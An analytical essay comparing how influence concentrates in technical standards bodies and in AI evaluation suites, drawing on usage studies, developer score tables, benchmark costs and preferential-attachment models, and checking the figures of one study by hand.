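Consortia have also competed with each other for users without ISO's involvement. The Blu-ray Disc Association and the DVD Forum promoted rival video discs until the market settled on Blu-ray. In other cases, a consortium helped an older body's standard succeed. IEEE wrote the wireless networking standard 802.11, but the Wi-Fi Alliance gave it a name that shoppers could remember and tested whether products worked together. Biddle considers this work as important as publishing the standard.

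Official standing changed least. CADE's *INSTAR*, a summary of a report on information technology standards, notes that W3C, IETF, OASIS and IEEE lack the formal recognition that EU law gives CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Since 2012 the European Commission has been able to identify individual consortium specifications that public buyers may cite when they purchase information technology, but this does not give the consortium itself that general recognition.

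*Trends in ICT standards* (Blind and Gauch, 2008) compares the technical fields covered by consortia and formal bodies and finds that they mostly work on the same issues. It concludes that the two complement each other. The overlap doesn't fully establish this, because competitors would also work in the same fields. But document formats and Wi-Fi show how the work can fit together, with one group writing a text and another approving or promoting it.

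Governments have made a similar division among their own institutions. *Low-Cost Institutions* (Abbott and Faude, 2020) covers bodies that states, officials or private groups create without a treaty. Over three decades, the number of informal organisations of governments rose from 27 to 72, networks of officials from 25 to 141, and public-private partnerships from 26 to 167. Such bodies are easier to create, change and leave than treaty organisations, and founders can use them to bypass countries that would block a decision.

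Abbott and Faude find that most low-cost institutions complement the older ones. Low-cost institutions work well for sharing information and coordinating technical work, but they can't make binding rules or enforce them strongly, so they are a poor choice when the parties disagree sharply over who should gain, or when cheating is tempting and hard to detect. They can still weaken treaty organisations by giving states an alternative.

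The comparison with standards is only partial, because ISO, like a consortium, isn't a treaty organisation and cannot force anyone to follow its standards. Its advantage over a consortium comes from the governments and buyers who accept its approval. If they accepted consortium standards just as readily, ISO would lose much of that advantage even if its own procedures did not change.

### The Internet's new centres

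The Internet's standards are the strongest evidence that a new group can do without the older bodies. The IETF's protocols beat Open Systems Interconnection, the ISO and IEC project. People could download the IETF's documents for free and try software that already worked, and network effects then favoured the Internet as it grew. The American government also helped by paying for much of the early network.

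W3C took a similar path with the web. In 2003 it adopted a royalty-free patent policy, which Contreras places among the industry's wider patent disputes. In Lerner and Tirole's terms, this was a large concession to users, and it removed one reason to look for an alternative. HTML and PDF were already in wide use when they became formal standards through ISO, so ISO's approval could add official standing but had little to do with their original success.

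Updegrove told ASTM's *Technology, Standards and Today's SDOs* that some consortia existed to write a single standard, while W3C and OASIS had become lasting centres of expertise in their fields. A company that wants to change how web browsers work now has much the same reasons to go to an established group as a container manufacturer has to go to ISO.

The Linux Foundation grew even faster. It started in 2000 to support the Linux operating system and later hosted other projects, most of which produce shared software instead of written specifications. According to Biddle, it had 10 projects in 2013 and 156 in early 2019. Its revenue rose from $23 million in 2013 to $81 million in 2017, and its staff from 39 to 178. None of the other organisations in Biddle's database of 132 American consortia and standards bodies grew nearly as fast. In 2018 it announced that it would take in the Joint Development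 Foundation, the supplier of ready-made consortia.

Lower entry costs thus produced many new groups and also a large organisation, the Linux Foundation, that earns its income by hosting them. The Foundation supplies legal protection, staff and events, while the projects make their own technical decisions, much as ISO's committees do under a common rulebook. Open-source licences also limit the Foundation's power, because anyone who dislikes a project's direction can copy the code and develop it separately. But the two versions may then become incompatible, so most users have a reason to stay with the original.

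## How concentrated is influence over AI evaluation suites?

Publishing an evaluation suite is even easier than founding a consortium, because a research team doesn't have to win a ballot or find partners. As a result, thousands of suites exist. But studies of usage find that a few suites receive most of the use, and that a few institutions created those suites. The evidence is stronger for academic research up to 2020 than for the suites AI companies report scores on today.

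### Twelve institutions and half of all use

The best historical data come from Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine-learning papers, datasets and results. Researchers at Facebook AI Research created it, and anyone could add to it. Koch and colleagues downloaded the catalogue in June 2021. For each dataset, they looked up the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it and counted the papers that used the dataset. They found 43,140 uses of 1,933 datasets.

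Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of these uses. The Gini coefficient across institutions rose over time and passed 0.80. We can't tell from these figures whether any one institution dominates. If the twelve split half of the uses equally, they would add only about 0.02 to the HHI.

Koch and colleagues also measured concentration within individual tasks, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. Their regression, which controlled for the number of papers on each task and the task's age, predicted that a task's Gini would rise by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. By 2020 the median task had a Gini of 0.60, somewhat below the corrected 0.69 in the earlier example of ten suites.

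Concentration rose even though researchers were making many new datasets. In the median task, people working on that task created 62.5 percent of the datasets in use, but datasets from other tasks accounted for 57.8 percent of usage. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49 percent of papers used a dataset designed for that purpose.

Language research relied less on borrowed datasets than the rest of the field did. In the median language task, 76 percent of the datasets were specific to the task, and borrowed ones accounted for only 27.4 percent of use. Concentration also rose more slowly in language research, though the direction of the trend changed in some versions of the regression. Koch and colleagues suggest that language data may be easier to collect and label, or that larger research communities may be better able to support their own datasets. The difference matters today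 because most of the leading suites test language models.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. Researchers reported results at three or more different times for only 51 percent of them. The most used 10 percent of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90 percent, and in vision the top 5 percent matched the other 95 percent.

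Part of this gap comes from age, because older datasets have had more years to collect users. But the gap is still large among datasets of the same age. When Ott and colleagues compared only datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22 percent in language and the top 21 percent in vision matched the rest.

Ott and colleagues and Koch and colleagues both used Papers With Code, so their findings aren't independent. The catalogue linked papers to datasets partly by searching the text for dataset names, and people use datasets to train systems as well as to evaluate them. Some of the 43,140 uses therefore had little to do with evaluation.

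More recent conference papers suggest that established suites kept their users as new ones multiplied. In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 104,482 papers from 22 conferences. Benchmark papers rose from about 10 percent of the total in 2022 to 18 percent in the incomplete data for 2025, or thousands of papers a year. Yet the number of papers using three established suites also rose sharply from 2023: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems. Research on language models was growing quickly, so the increase doesn't prove that the three suites gained a larger share of use.

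### A score for each institution

Koch and colleagues measured use up to 2021, before the boom in large language models. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure institutions' influence in the later period. It compares the organisations that make models with those that make suites.

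Their data on models came from a Stanford catalogue of 418 models released up to February 2025. For suites, they used a registry kept by Evidently AI, a software company. It listed 248 suites in June 2025, of which 134 had a public paper, code and data under an open licence.

Each suite *b* received a score based on its citations in research papers and its stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and use stars to bookmark projects they like:

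a_b = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

Cebrian and colleagues then divided the score equally among the different institutions to which the suite's authors belonged. An institution's authority is the sum of its portions:

A_i = sum of (a_b / n_b) over all suites with an author at institution *i*

Here n_b is the number of institutions behind suite *b*. With natural logarithms, a suite with 999 citations and 999 stars scores about 8.6. If its authors come from four institutions, each institution receives about 2.2.

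The logarithm has a large effect on the ranking. Two suites with 99 citations and 99 stars each together count for as much as one suite with 9,999 of each. An institution can therefore gain authority by helping to write many little-known suites. The score probably reflects how many suites an institution has worked on more than how much people use them.

Cebrian and colleagues found 424 institutions. The top three held 31, 9.4 and 8.3 percent of all authority, or about 49 percent together, and the top ten held more than 60 percent. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83 percent of the evaluation suites.

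Cebrian and colleagues concluded that influence over evaluation was more concentrated than influence over model development. The most prolific developer had made about 17 percent of the models and the top eight had made about half, while more than a hundred other organisations had made the rest.

### Do the numbers fit together?

The published figures for institutions contradict each other. The largest share, 0.31, adds 0.096 to the HHI when squared, and the next two bring the total to 0.112. The other 421 institutions can only raise it. But Cebrian and colleagues report an HHI of 0.042 in the text, and a table of robustness tests starts from 0.020.

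| Published figure | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Top three shares of 31, 9.4 and 8.3 percent | HHI of at least 0.11 |
| HHI of 0.042 | No institution has more than about 20 percent |
| HHI of 0.020 | No institution has more than about 14 percent |

The Gini coefficients don't match either. The text gives 0.89 for authority across institutions, and a chart gives 0.889 for the number of suites across countries. Two such different distributions are unlikely to have almost the same Gini, so the country figure may have ended up in the text by mistake. The robustness table starts from a Gini of 0.675. That table can't refer to countries, because three countries with 83 percent of the suites would produce an HHI of at least 0.23. The published shares of the leading institutions are compatible with either Gini, so they don't settle which is right.

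A category for missing data may explain the HHI of 0.042. The list of institutions includes an "Unknown / unlisted" entry, and about a quarter of the suites lacked structured information about their authors' institutions. If the 31 percent belongs to this entry and Cebrian and colleagues left it out of the HHI calculation, the known institutions would share the remaining 69 percent, and the top two would have 13.6 and 12.0 percent of that remainder. The squares of these two shares add up to 0.033, and the other institutions would bring the total to about 0.04.

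This is a conjecture, because leaving out any holder of 31 percent would give the same result. If it is correct, the contrast with model production disappears, because the leading known institution would have a smaller share of authority (13.6 percent) than the leading developer has of models (17 percent). The figures for models imply an HHI between 0.046 and about 0.09. Evaluation is therefore more concentrated than model production if the published shares are right, but slightly less concentrated if the HHI of 0.042 for evaluation is right.

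The affiliations are uncertain. Cebrian and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify each author's main institution in the year of the paper. When a language model lacks the answer, it may name a famous university or company, which would inflate the largest shares. The largest shares could also be understated. According to the description of the data, nobody merged different names for the same institution, although the limitations section mentions tables for doing so. Without merging, "Google" and "Google Research" would count as two institutions, each with a smaller share than the two combined.

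One suite also distorts part of the analysis. BIG-bench, a collaboration to write tests for language models, has about 450 authors. In the network Cebrian and colleagues drew to connect suites, authors and institutions, BIG-bench is linked to 18.8 percent of the nodes and accounts for about a tenth of all links. Google ranks first among institutions by number of links, with roughly 420, but a single project with hundreds of authors can push an institution up that ranking.

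The authority score is less vulnerable because it counts BIG-bench once, however many people wrote it. But it divides that credit among many institutions, so each gets a tiny share. Institutions that appear in the data only because of BIG-bench therefore raise the Gini, as the unused suites did in the earlier example, without giving the leading institutions any more influence.

The broad finding holds despite these problems, because authority in this registry is very unequal on either Gini, and Koch and colleagues earlier found the same pattern with different data and a more direct measure of use. The lead of the United States, China and the United Kingdom is probably real too, although the registry favours English-language projects. The 31 percent share, the Gini of 0.89 and the comparison with model production should be recalculated from Cebrian and colleagues' public data before anyone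 relies on them.

Even a corrected score would be a poor guide to adoption. Cebrian and colleagues found that only three of their 20 highest-scoring suites were among the core tests in HELM, a Stanford project that runs many suites on the same models. None were in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a well-known public ranking of models. Researchers often cite a suite to discuss or criticise it, so its citations can rise without anyone running it.

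### What developers report about their own models

Companies usually publish a table of scores when they release a model. They choose which suites to include, and they have a commercial reason to pick ones that customers and rivals take seriously. A suite's appearance in several competitors' tables is therefore better evidence of adoption than citations, though still imperfect because companies can leave out suites on which their models do badly.

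Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* checked which suites the developers of seven well-known models had reported results on. It covered nine suites or groups of related suites for general capability, and nine for safety and other aspects of responsible AI, such as fairness and factual accuracy.

| Model | Capability suites reported (of 9) | Safety and responsible-AI suites reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
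| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible results for capability, but only 5 of the 63 for safety and responsible AI. According to Stanford HAI, MMLU, GPQA, AIME and SWE-bench Verified have become the shared standard for reporting capability. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, AIME is a school mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can fix real software bugs.

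The table shows that a few capability suites are widely used, but hardly any safety suite has been adopted by several leading developers. Developers do test their models for safety, but mostly with internal tests whose results outsiders can't easily compare. Each company therefore has a great deal of influence over how people judge the safety of its own models. The table can't show what share of all reported scores comes from these nine groups, because Stanford HAI chose them in advance.

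Later releases show a similar overlap in capability suites. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) collected the score tables for five models released in March or April 2026: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, and the Chinese models GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. They kept the suites that at least two of the five releases reported, then removed duplicates and suites on subjects outside their study.

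The published list mixes suites from the release tables with others from an academic conference and doesn't label which are which, so it doesn't give a reliable count. Judging by where the suites first appeared, those from the release tables include GPQA Diamond (a harder subset of GPQA), SWE-bench Verified, Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench 2 and OSWorld-Verified. Competing Chinese and American companies report scores on many of the same tests, most of which come from American institutions.

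*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares 34 models from ten developers on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, using data up to March 2026. The comparison was possible only because all ten had models with scores on both suites. Most such scores come from the developers themselves, and independent checks arrive weeks or months after a release.

The choice of suites can change quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it highlighted results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests abstract reasoning, and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which covers advanced mathematics. The Next Web (2026) also listed Terminal-Bench 4.0 among the scores. In under a year, newer versions had replaced ARC-AGI-2 from the Stanford table and Terminal-Bench 2 from the spring releases.

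Not all rivals had adopted the new suites by then. Vellum, a software company that compared the scores, found that OpenAI's table had no ARC-AGI-3 result for Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. A suite can therefore be prominent in one company's announcement without being a shared standard.

### Who maintains the suites now?

The suites that appear in these release tables have a varied group of stewards.

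| Suite | What it tests | Who created or maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Researchers led from New York University |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | OpenAI, which selected the tasks from a suite by a Princeton-led team |
| Terminal-Bench | Work in a computer's command line | A team that began at Stanford and the Laude Institute |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
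| OSWorld-Verified | Using desktop software | XLang Lab at the University of Hong Kong |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI | Abstract reasoning | ARC Prize Foundation |
| GDPval | Professional work | OpenAI |
| AIME | School mathematics | Mathematical Association of America |

No institution produced most of these suites, and only OpenAI appears more than once. The producers include universities, non-profits and companies. One of them, the Mathematical Association of America, writes AIME for school students rather than to test AI.

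The table understates how long a successful steward's influence can last. Newer versions of the same suites replaced ARC-AGI-2 and Terminal-Bench 2, so attention stayed with the same projects even though the scores changed. Counting by steward would therefore show much less turnover than counting by suite. The evidence comes from only a few releases, so it is too early to know whether this will continue.

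These stewards face pressure to publish harder versions as models approach the maximum score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, about 98 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

Developers can also write new versions of a benchmark themselves. OpenAI worried that its model might have seen the older software flaws in ExploitBench during training, so it wrote an internal version based on flaws from June to August 2026. The precaution was sensible, but it meant that OpenAI was writing a test for its own model.

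The steward of an evaluation suite can affect which company appears to be ahead by deciding which tasks to keep, even if the suite's name stays the same. Wang and colleagues used an AI system to look for faulty tasks, such as questions with wrong answers or instructions that omit something essential. Removing those tasks raised average scores by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the ranking of models.

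The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed changes to 22 of its 89 tasks. OpenAI went further and stopped using SWE-bench Verified for internal evaluation, giving two examples of unreliable tasks. OpenAI didn't need a vote to do this, but it had no power to make other companies stop using the benchmark.

Whoever runs a test also has influence, and that isn't always the steward. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs. Scores from different organisations could be compared on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold.

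These differences can come from the settings and instructions each tester uses. Almost all the results lacked some of the information needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside evaluator tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developer disclosed none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluator disclosed about 17 percent on average. Even when a steward writes the tasks and the scoring rule, developers can still affect their own scores through choices nobody else can see.

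Developers were the only source for 15.1 percent of results on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, but for 0.8 percent of results on safety benchmarks. This fits the Stanford table, in which developers rarely reported results on shared safety suites. Outsiders run safety suites, but companies seldom include the results in their announcements.

Some organisations both maintain and select evaluation suites. Stanford HAI says the evaluators Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena play a major role in how people see model performance. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, Artificial Analysis uses an overall score, the Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. Three of them carry the company's initials, including AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that the company developed. Two others, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, share part of their name. Readers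 who look only at the overall score accept the company's choice and weighting of tests.

Such an index could concentrate influence even if hundreds of institutions write suites. A new suite added to the index immediately affects the ranking of every model listed there, while an institution whose suite is left out has to persuade developers one at a time to use it. None of the studies measures this effect or includes the private tests that government institutes run on new models.

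Nobody has published each steward's share of use for 2026, so a current HHI isn't available. Calculating one would require deciding who owns each suite as well as counting how often it is used. For example, Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, but Vellum reports Epoch AI's disclosure that OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it. Treating Epoch AI as the only steward would miss the influence of OpenAI, whose models the suite tests.

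## Does making new evaluation suites cheaper reduce concentration?

Almost any research team can now afford to write and publish a simple evaluation suite. But the most demanding suites have become expensive to run, and everyone who uses them has to pay that cost again. As suites become cheaper to create, there should therefore be more of them, but they may not necessarily draw use away from the established ones.

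### What has become cheaper

Language models can draft test questions, sample answers and grading code, all of which researchers used to write by hand.

Creators of evaluation suites also no longer have to build their own testing software. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of scientific research tasks, runs on Inspect, an open-source program for evaluating AI systems. *AstaBench* adds a toolkit that anyone can use to combine tests into a suite, calculate the cost of each run and publish a leaderboard. The toolkit uses a fixed list of prices, so a price cut doesn't make systems tested later look cheaper.

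Publishing the finished suite is easy too. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes repositories such as Hugging Face Datasets, Kaggle and OpenML, which store datasets and help people find them. Hugging Face and Kaggle can also give a dataset a permanent identifier so researchers can cite it.

For some suites, even the first round of testing is affordable. *PiSAs* (2026) tests whether AI agents that serve several people share information only where it is appropriate. Running and grading one scenario cost about $0.24 on average. The main set of tests, which compared three ways of organising the agents over roughly 6,500 runs, cost about $1,550.

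### What is still expensive

Agents usually cost much more to test than models that answer a question in one reply. An agent may read files, run programs and revise its work over many steps, and the tester pays for the model at each step. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), testing a leading model once on SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and a team improving an agent may need dozens of such runs.

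Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, published a wider set of cost figures in April in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The table gives some of them.

| Suite | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022 prices) | One language model, 42 kinds of test | $85 to $10,926 for models that charge by use |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
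| GAIA | One agent, tasks for a general assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The ranges are wide because testers can choose cheap or expensive models and let an agent work longer. Spending more doesn't reliably improve the score. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and solved 28.5 percent of the tasks, while another cost $1,686 and solved 57.6 percent.

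These costs add up quickly for anyone comparing several systems. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that tests agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on nine models and nine suites. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running a single agent on eight of HAL's suites at roughly $800. But an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt, so measuring reliability requires repeated runs. Running each test eight times would raise HAL's cost to about $320,000.

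Researchers have greatly reduced the cost of running suites of simple questions. They cut MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100 while keeping the error to about 2 percent. For agent suites, the best method drops the tasks that almost all agents pass or almost all fail, but this reduces the cost only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. No general method works for suites in which each test involves training a new model.

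Hugging Face concludes that "whoever can pay for the evaluation gets to write the leaderboard". This is a fair worry for universities and journalists who want to check a company's claims, but a $9,500 test is a tiny expense for a developer that spends $50 million on training a model. The expense mainly concentrates the power to run tests, and a small team can still write a suite that large companies pay to run.

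It does give established suites an advantage, though. A score of 40 percent on a new suite means little until readers know how other models did. If a suite costs as much to run as PaperBench, its creators need about $95,000 to publish one result for each of ten models. An established suite already has results for other models, and people other than its creators paid for many of them.

Building an evaluation suite also takes expert work, which language models have only partly reduced. PaperBench's grading scheme contains 8,316 criteria for its 20 papers. A language model can draft criteria like these, but an expert still has to check them. RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with people on seven research engineering tasks, required 71 attempts by human experts for the comparison.

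Checking tasks is evidently hard even for specialists. Wang and colleagues' AI auditor found major faults in 25.7 percent of 34,285 tasks from 168 suites. The rate was 13.2 percent in mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, and 42.2 percent in safety and alignment. If language models make tasks easier to write but not to check, the number of suites will grow faster than the number of good ones.

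Keeping test questions secret costs money for as long as the suite is in use. Public questions can end up in training data, and a model may then score well because it has memorized the answers. A steward that keeps its questions private has to run the tests itself or trust someone else to run them, and it needs a supply of new questions in case the old ones leak.

Cheaper software doesn't give evaluators access to unreleased models either. Only the developer can grant that access, and evaluators without it have to publish after the company's own scores have shaped opinion. The fall in costs therefore resembles ISO's cheaper memberships, which let more countries join but didn't pay for the engineers those countries needed in order to lead.

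### A simulation of newcomers and incumbents

Cebrian and colleagues used a simple computer simulation to ask whether more new suites would reduce concentration. At each step, one evaluator arrives. With probability γ, the evaluator publishes a new suite. Otherwise the evaluator chooses an existing suite, and the probability of choosing suite *i* is

P_i = A_i^α × exp(−β × O_i) / (the sum of the same expression over all suites)

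A_i is the suite's authority, which rises by 1 each time someone chooses the suite. The exponent α sets the strength of cumulative advantage. Cebrian and colleagues set α to 1.5, so a suite with twice the authority of another is about 2.8 times as attractive.

O_i, called overfit debt, measures how worn out a suite is from repeated use. It rises by 1 with each use and falls slowly while people choose other suites. β sets how strongly this debt reduces a suite's appeal. With β at 0.05, every 14 points of debt roughly halve that appeal.

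Each run lasted 10,000 steps. Cebrian and colleagues varied the penalty from 0 to 0.05 and the rate at which new suites appeared from one per million steps to two per thousand. At the highest rate, a run would produce about 20 new suites. They measured concentration with the HHI.

When new suites hardly ever appeared, one suite ended up with nearly all the authority, however strong the penalty for overuse. Once the rate reached about one new suite per 10,000 steps, the HHI fell below 0.2 and stayed low at almost any penalty. Cebrian and colleagues concluded that the rate of new suites matters far more than how strongly people avoid overused ones.

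The formula is simple enough to check by hand, and it contradicts this claim. If the claim were right, making suites cheaper to create could spread influence without any other change.

### Checking the simulation by hand

With no penalty for overuse, an incumbent with an authority of 5,000 is 5,000^1.5, or about 354,000, times as attractive as a newcomer with an authority of 1. The next evaluator therefore has about a 3 in a million chance of choosing the newcomer. The newcomer's chance of being chosen even once in the next 5,000 steps is below 1 percent.

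Without a penalty, adding more newcomers barely reduces concentration once an incumbent is well ahead, because each newcomer faces the same odds. Even with 20 newcomers, the incumbent would keep nearly all the authority and the HHI would stay close to 1.

Now set the penalty at 0.05. The newcomer and the incumbent are equally attractive when

0.05 × (difference in debt) = 1.5 × ln(5,000)

which gives a difference of about 256. An incumbent that has been the only suite in use for 5,000 steps has a debt of about 5,000, far more than that. The next evaluator will almost certainly choose the newcomer.

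A much smaller penalty would be enough. With a debt of 5,000, the odds are even at a penalty of about 0.0026, near the bottom of the range that Cebrian and colleagues tried. Raising the penalty further doesn't change who wins the next choice. This may be why they found that its strength mattered little, even though removing it would bring the incumbent back.

How much use the newcomer gets depends on how quickly people forgive overuse. Cebrian and colleagues write that the debts of the other suites decay by "a small constant", which they set at 0.1. If this means subtracting 0.1 at each step, the newcomer would get nearly all of the next 4,500 choices before the two suites became equally attractive. If it means a fall of 10 percent at each step, they would become equally attractive after about 31 choices.

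The claim about the HHI is harder to explain. At a rate of one new suite per 10,000 steps, a run of 10,000 steps should add one suite on average. But the HHI can't be lower than 1 divided by the number of suites, so an HHI below 0.2 requires at least six suites. If a run began with one suite, the chance of adding at least five more would be about 0.4 percent.

The simulation might have begun with six or more suites, but Cebrian and colleagues don't say how many there were or how much authority they had. This explanation also conflicts with their result that one suite dominates when no new ones are published, whatever the penalty. With several suites at the start and a penalty of 0.05, evaluators would move from each worn-out suite to a fresher one, and use would spread among them even without new suites.

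No single starting point seems to produce both results at the stronger penalties. The code may include a rule that the article leaves out or may define the rate differently. According to the article, the public code reproduces all its results, so it should contain the starting conditions. Until somebody checks them, the figure of one new suite in 10,000 steps isn't a safe guide to policy.

The formula does support the claim that newcomers matter when incumbents wear out. This fits AI evaluation fairly well, because suites saturate and their questions leak. The wear also lasts longer than in the simulation, since a suite on which every leading model scores 99 percent doesn't become useful again after a period of disuse.

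But a real steward can publish a harder version under the same name, which the simulation doesn't allow. In the formula, this resets the suite's debt to zero but preserves most of its authority, so the newcomer's odds return to about 3 in a million. New versions of ARC-AGI and Terminal-Bench kept attention on existing projects in this way. Saturation therefore helps newcomers mainly when the steward responds slowly, runs out of money or loses people's trust.

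### When popularity grows faster than size

*Generalizations of Polya's urn Problem* (Chung, Handjani and Jungreis, 2003) studies almost the same process without the penalty. Balls go into bins one at a time. With probability *p*, a ball goes into a new bin. Otherwise it goes into an existing bin, with a probability proportional to the number of balls already there raised to some power. For AI evaluation, the bins are suites and the balls are uses.

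The outcome depends on whether the exponent is above 1. Chung and colleagues proved that if it is, a single bin eventually dominates, even though new bins never stop appearing. Almost every later ball either goes into that bin or starts a new one. With an exponent of 1.5, only a limited number of bins ever reach four balls, no matter how long the process runs.

In the long run, the dominant bin therefore holds a share of 1 − *p*, and the HHI approaches (1 − *p*)². The table shows how much entry it would take to lower the HHI.

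| Share of steps that create a new suite | Leader's long-run share | Long-run HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 99.8 percent | 0.996 |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 0.81 |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 0.25 |
| 56 percent | 44 percent | 0.19 |

The first row shows the highest rate of new suites in Cebrian and colleagues' simulation. Entry alone would push the HHI below 0.2 only if evaluators created new suites more often than they used existing ones. Most of these suites would be used only by their creators, so the lower HHI would hardly mean that authority had spread.

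Krapivsky and Redner reached a similar conclusion about networks in which a new member joins at every step and links to one existing member. *Organization of Growing Random Networks* describes the result for exponents above 1 as "winner take all", because one member ends up with links from almost all the others. Oliveira and Spencer (2005) later proved this rigorously in *Connectivity transitions in networks with super-linear preferential attachment*. At an exponent of 1.5, only a limited number of members ever receive three links. This matches the limit of four balls, since each bin starts with one ball.

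New suites have a better chance when the exponent is exactly 1. If a run begins with one suite and 10 percent of steps create a new one, the first suite holds about 40 percent of all uses on average after 10,000 steps, and its share keeps falling. Adding new suites is enough to spread use in this case, though slowly. If only 0.2 percent of steps created a new suite, the first would still hold about 98 percent after the same number of steps.

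Nobody knows which exponent fits AI evaluation. Cebrian and colleagues set theirs at 1.5 rather than estimating it from data. One could estimate it by checking whether a suite with twice as many users gains new ones twice as fast or more than twice as fast. The exponent matters more for policy than the cost of creating a suite, because it determines whether extra suites can gradually reduce the leader's share.

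The proofs also describe what happens eventually, which may be a long time away. *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback* points out that such results leave it unclear how quickly a monopoly will form. Suites may saturate and drop out of use before any of them gains a monopoly.

### Can a better suite overcome a popular one?

In these models, every suite is equally good. In practice, a newcomer might win users by being better than the incumbent. An experiment with music gives some idea of how far quality can overcome popularity.

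Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw no information about popularity. Others, split among eight separate "worlds", saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

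The same 48 songs therefore had eight chances to become hits, starting from zero each time. The choices of people who couldn't see the counts gave an independent measure of how good each song was.

Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal, because popular songs attracted still more downloads. It also made success harder to predict, since a song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects grew when the website made popularity more prominent. Quality still had some effect, because the best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

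A later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the popularity rankings to see whether false popularity could become real. Most songs that appeared popular became more popular, and most that appeared unpopular became less so, though the very best songs tended to recover in the long run.

Making suites cheaper to create might therefore help, because more attempts make an exceptional suite more likely. For a suite that is good but not exceptional, early attention may matter more than quality. A well-known university or company can attract that attention by putting its name on the suite, while an unknown team with an equally good one may never get it.

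Music is an imperfect comparison. A listener loses nothing by choosing a song that nobody else likes, but a developer that reports an unfamiliar suite gives customers a score they can't compare with anything. Popularity therefore probably matters more for suites than for songs. However, songs don't lose their value through repeated use in the way that saturated suites do.

### Did concentration fall as suites multiplied?

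The number of suites has grown so quickly that any strong effect of new suites on concentration should be visible by now. Cebrian and colleagues estimated that concentration fell by about 14 percent a year for influence over suites and about 28 percent a year for model production.

A fall of 14 percent a year would cut concentration by more than half in five years. But the 95 percent confidence intervals for both estimates include zero, so Cebrian and colleagues concluded that concentration had stayed broadly stable. A more cautious reading is that a few years of data aren't enough to distinguish no change from a substantial decline.

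Cebrian and colleagues also found somewhat lower concentration when they reduced the head start of older suites by counting only one year of recent attention. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.675 to 0.585 and the HHI from 0.020 to 0.015. About seven of the top ten stayed the same.

Recent attention is thus spread more evenly than total attention. New suites may be gaining users as older ones become less useful. Because the measure relies on citations, it could also be that recent papers discuss new suites that few people go on to use. The starting values also conflict with the HHI and Gini elsewhere in the same article, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

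Before the boom in language models, concentration rose within research tasks even as the number of datasets grew, although Koch and colleagues found that it rose more slowly in language research.

Neuromorphic engineering, the design of brain-inspired hardware, is a more recent example. Many of its datasets come from event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each point instead of full images. *LAND* (Cohen and Marcireau, 2026) lists 423 neuromorphic datasets. Publication had grown rapidly since 2021, partly because researchers could make synthetic data from simulations or by converting ordinary video.

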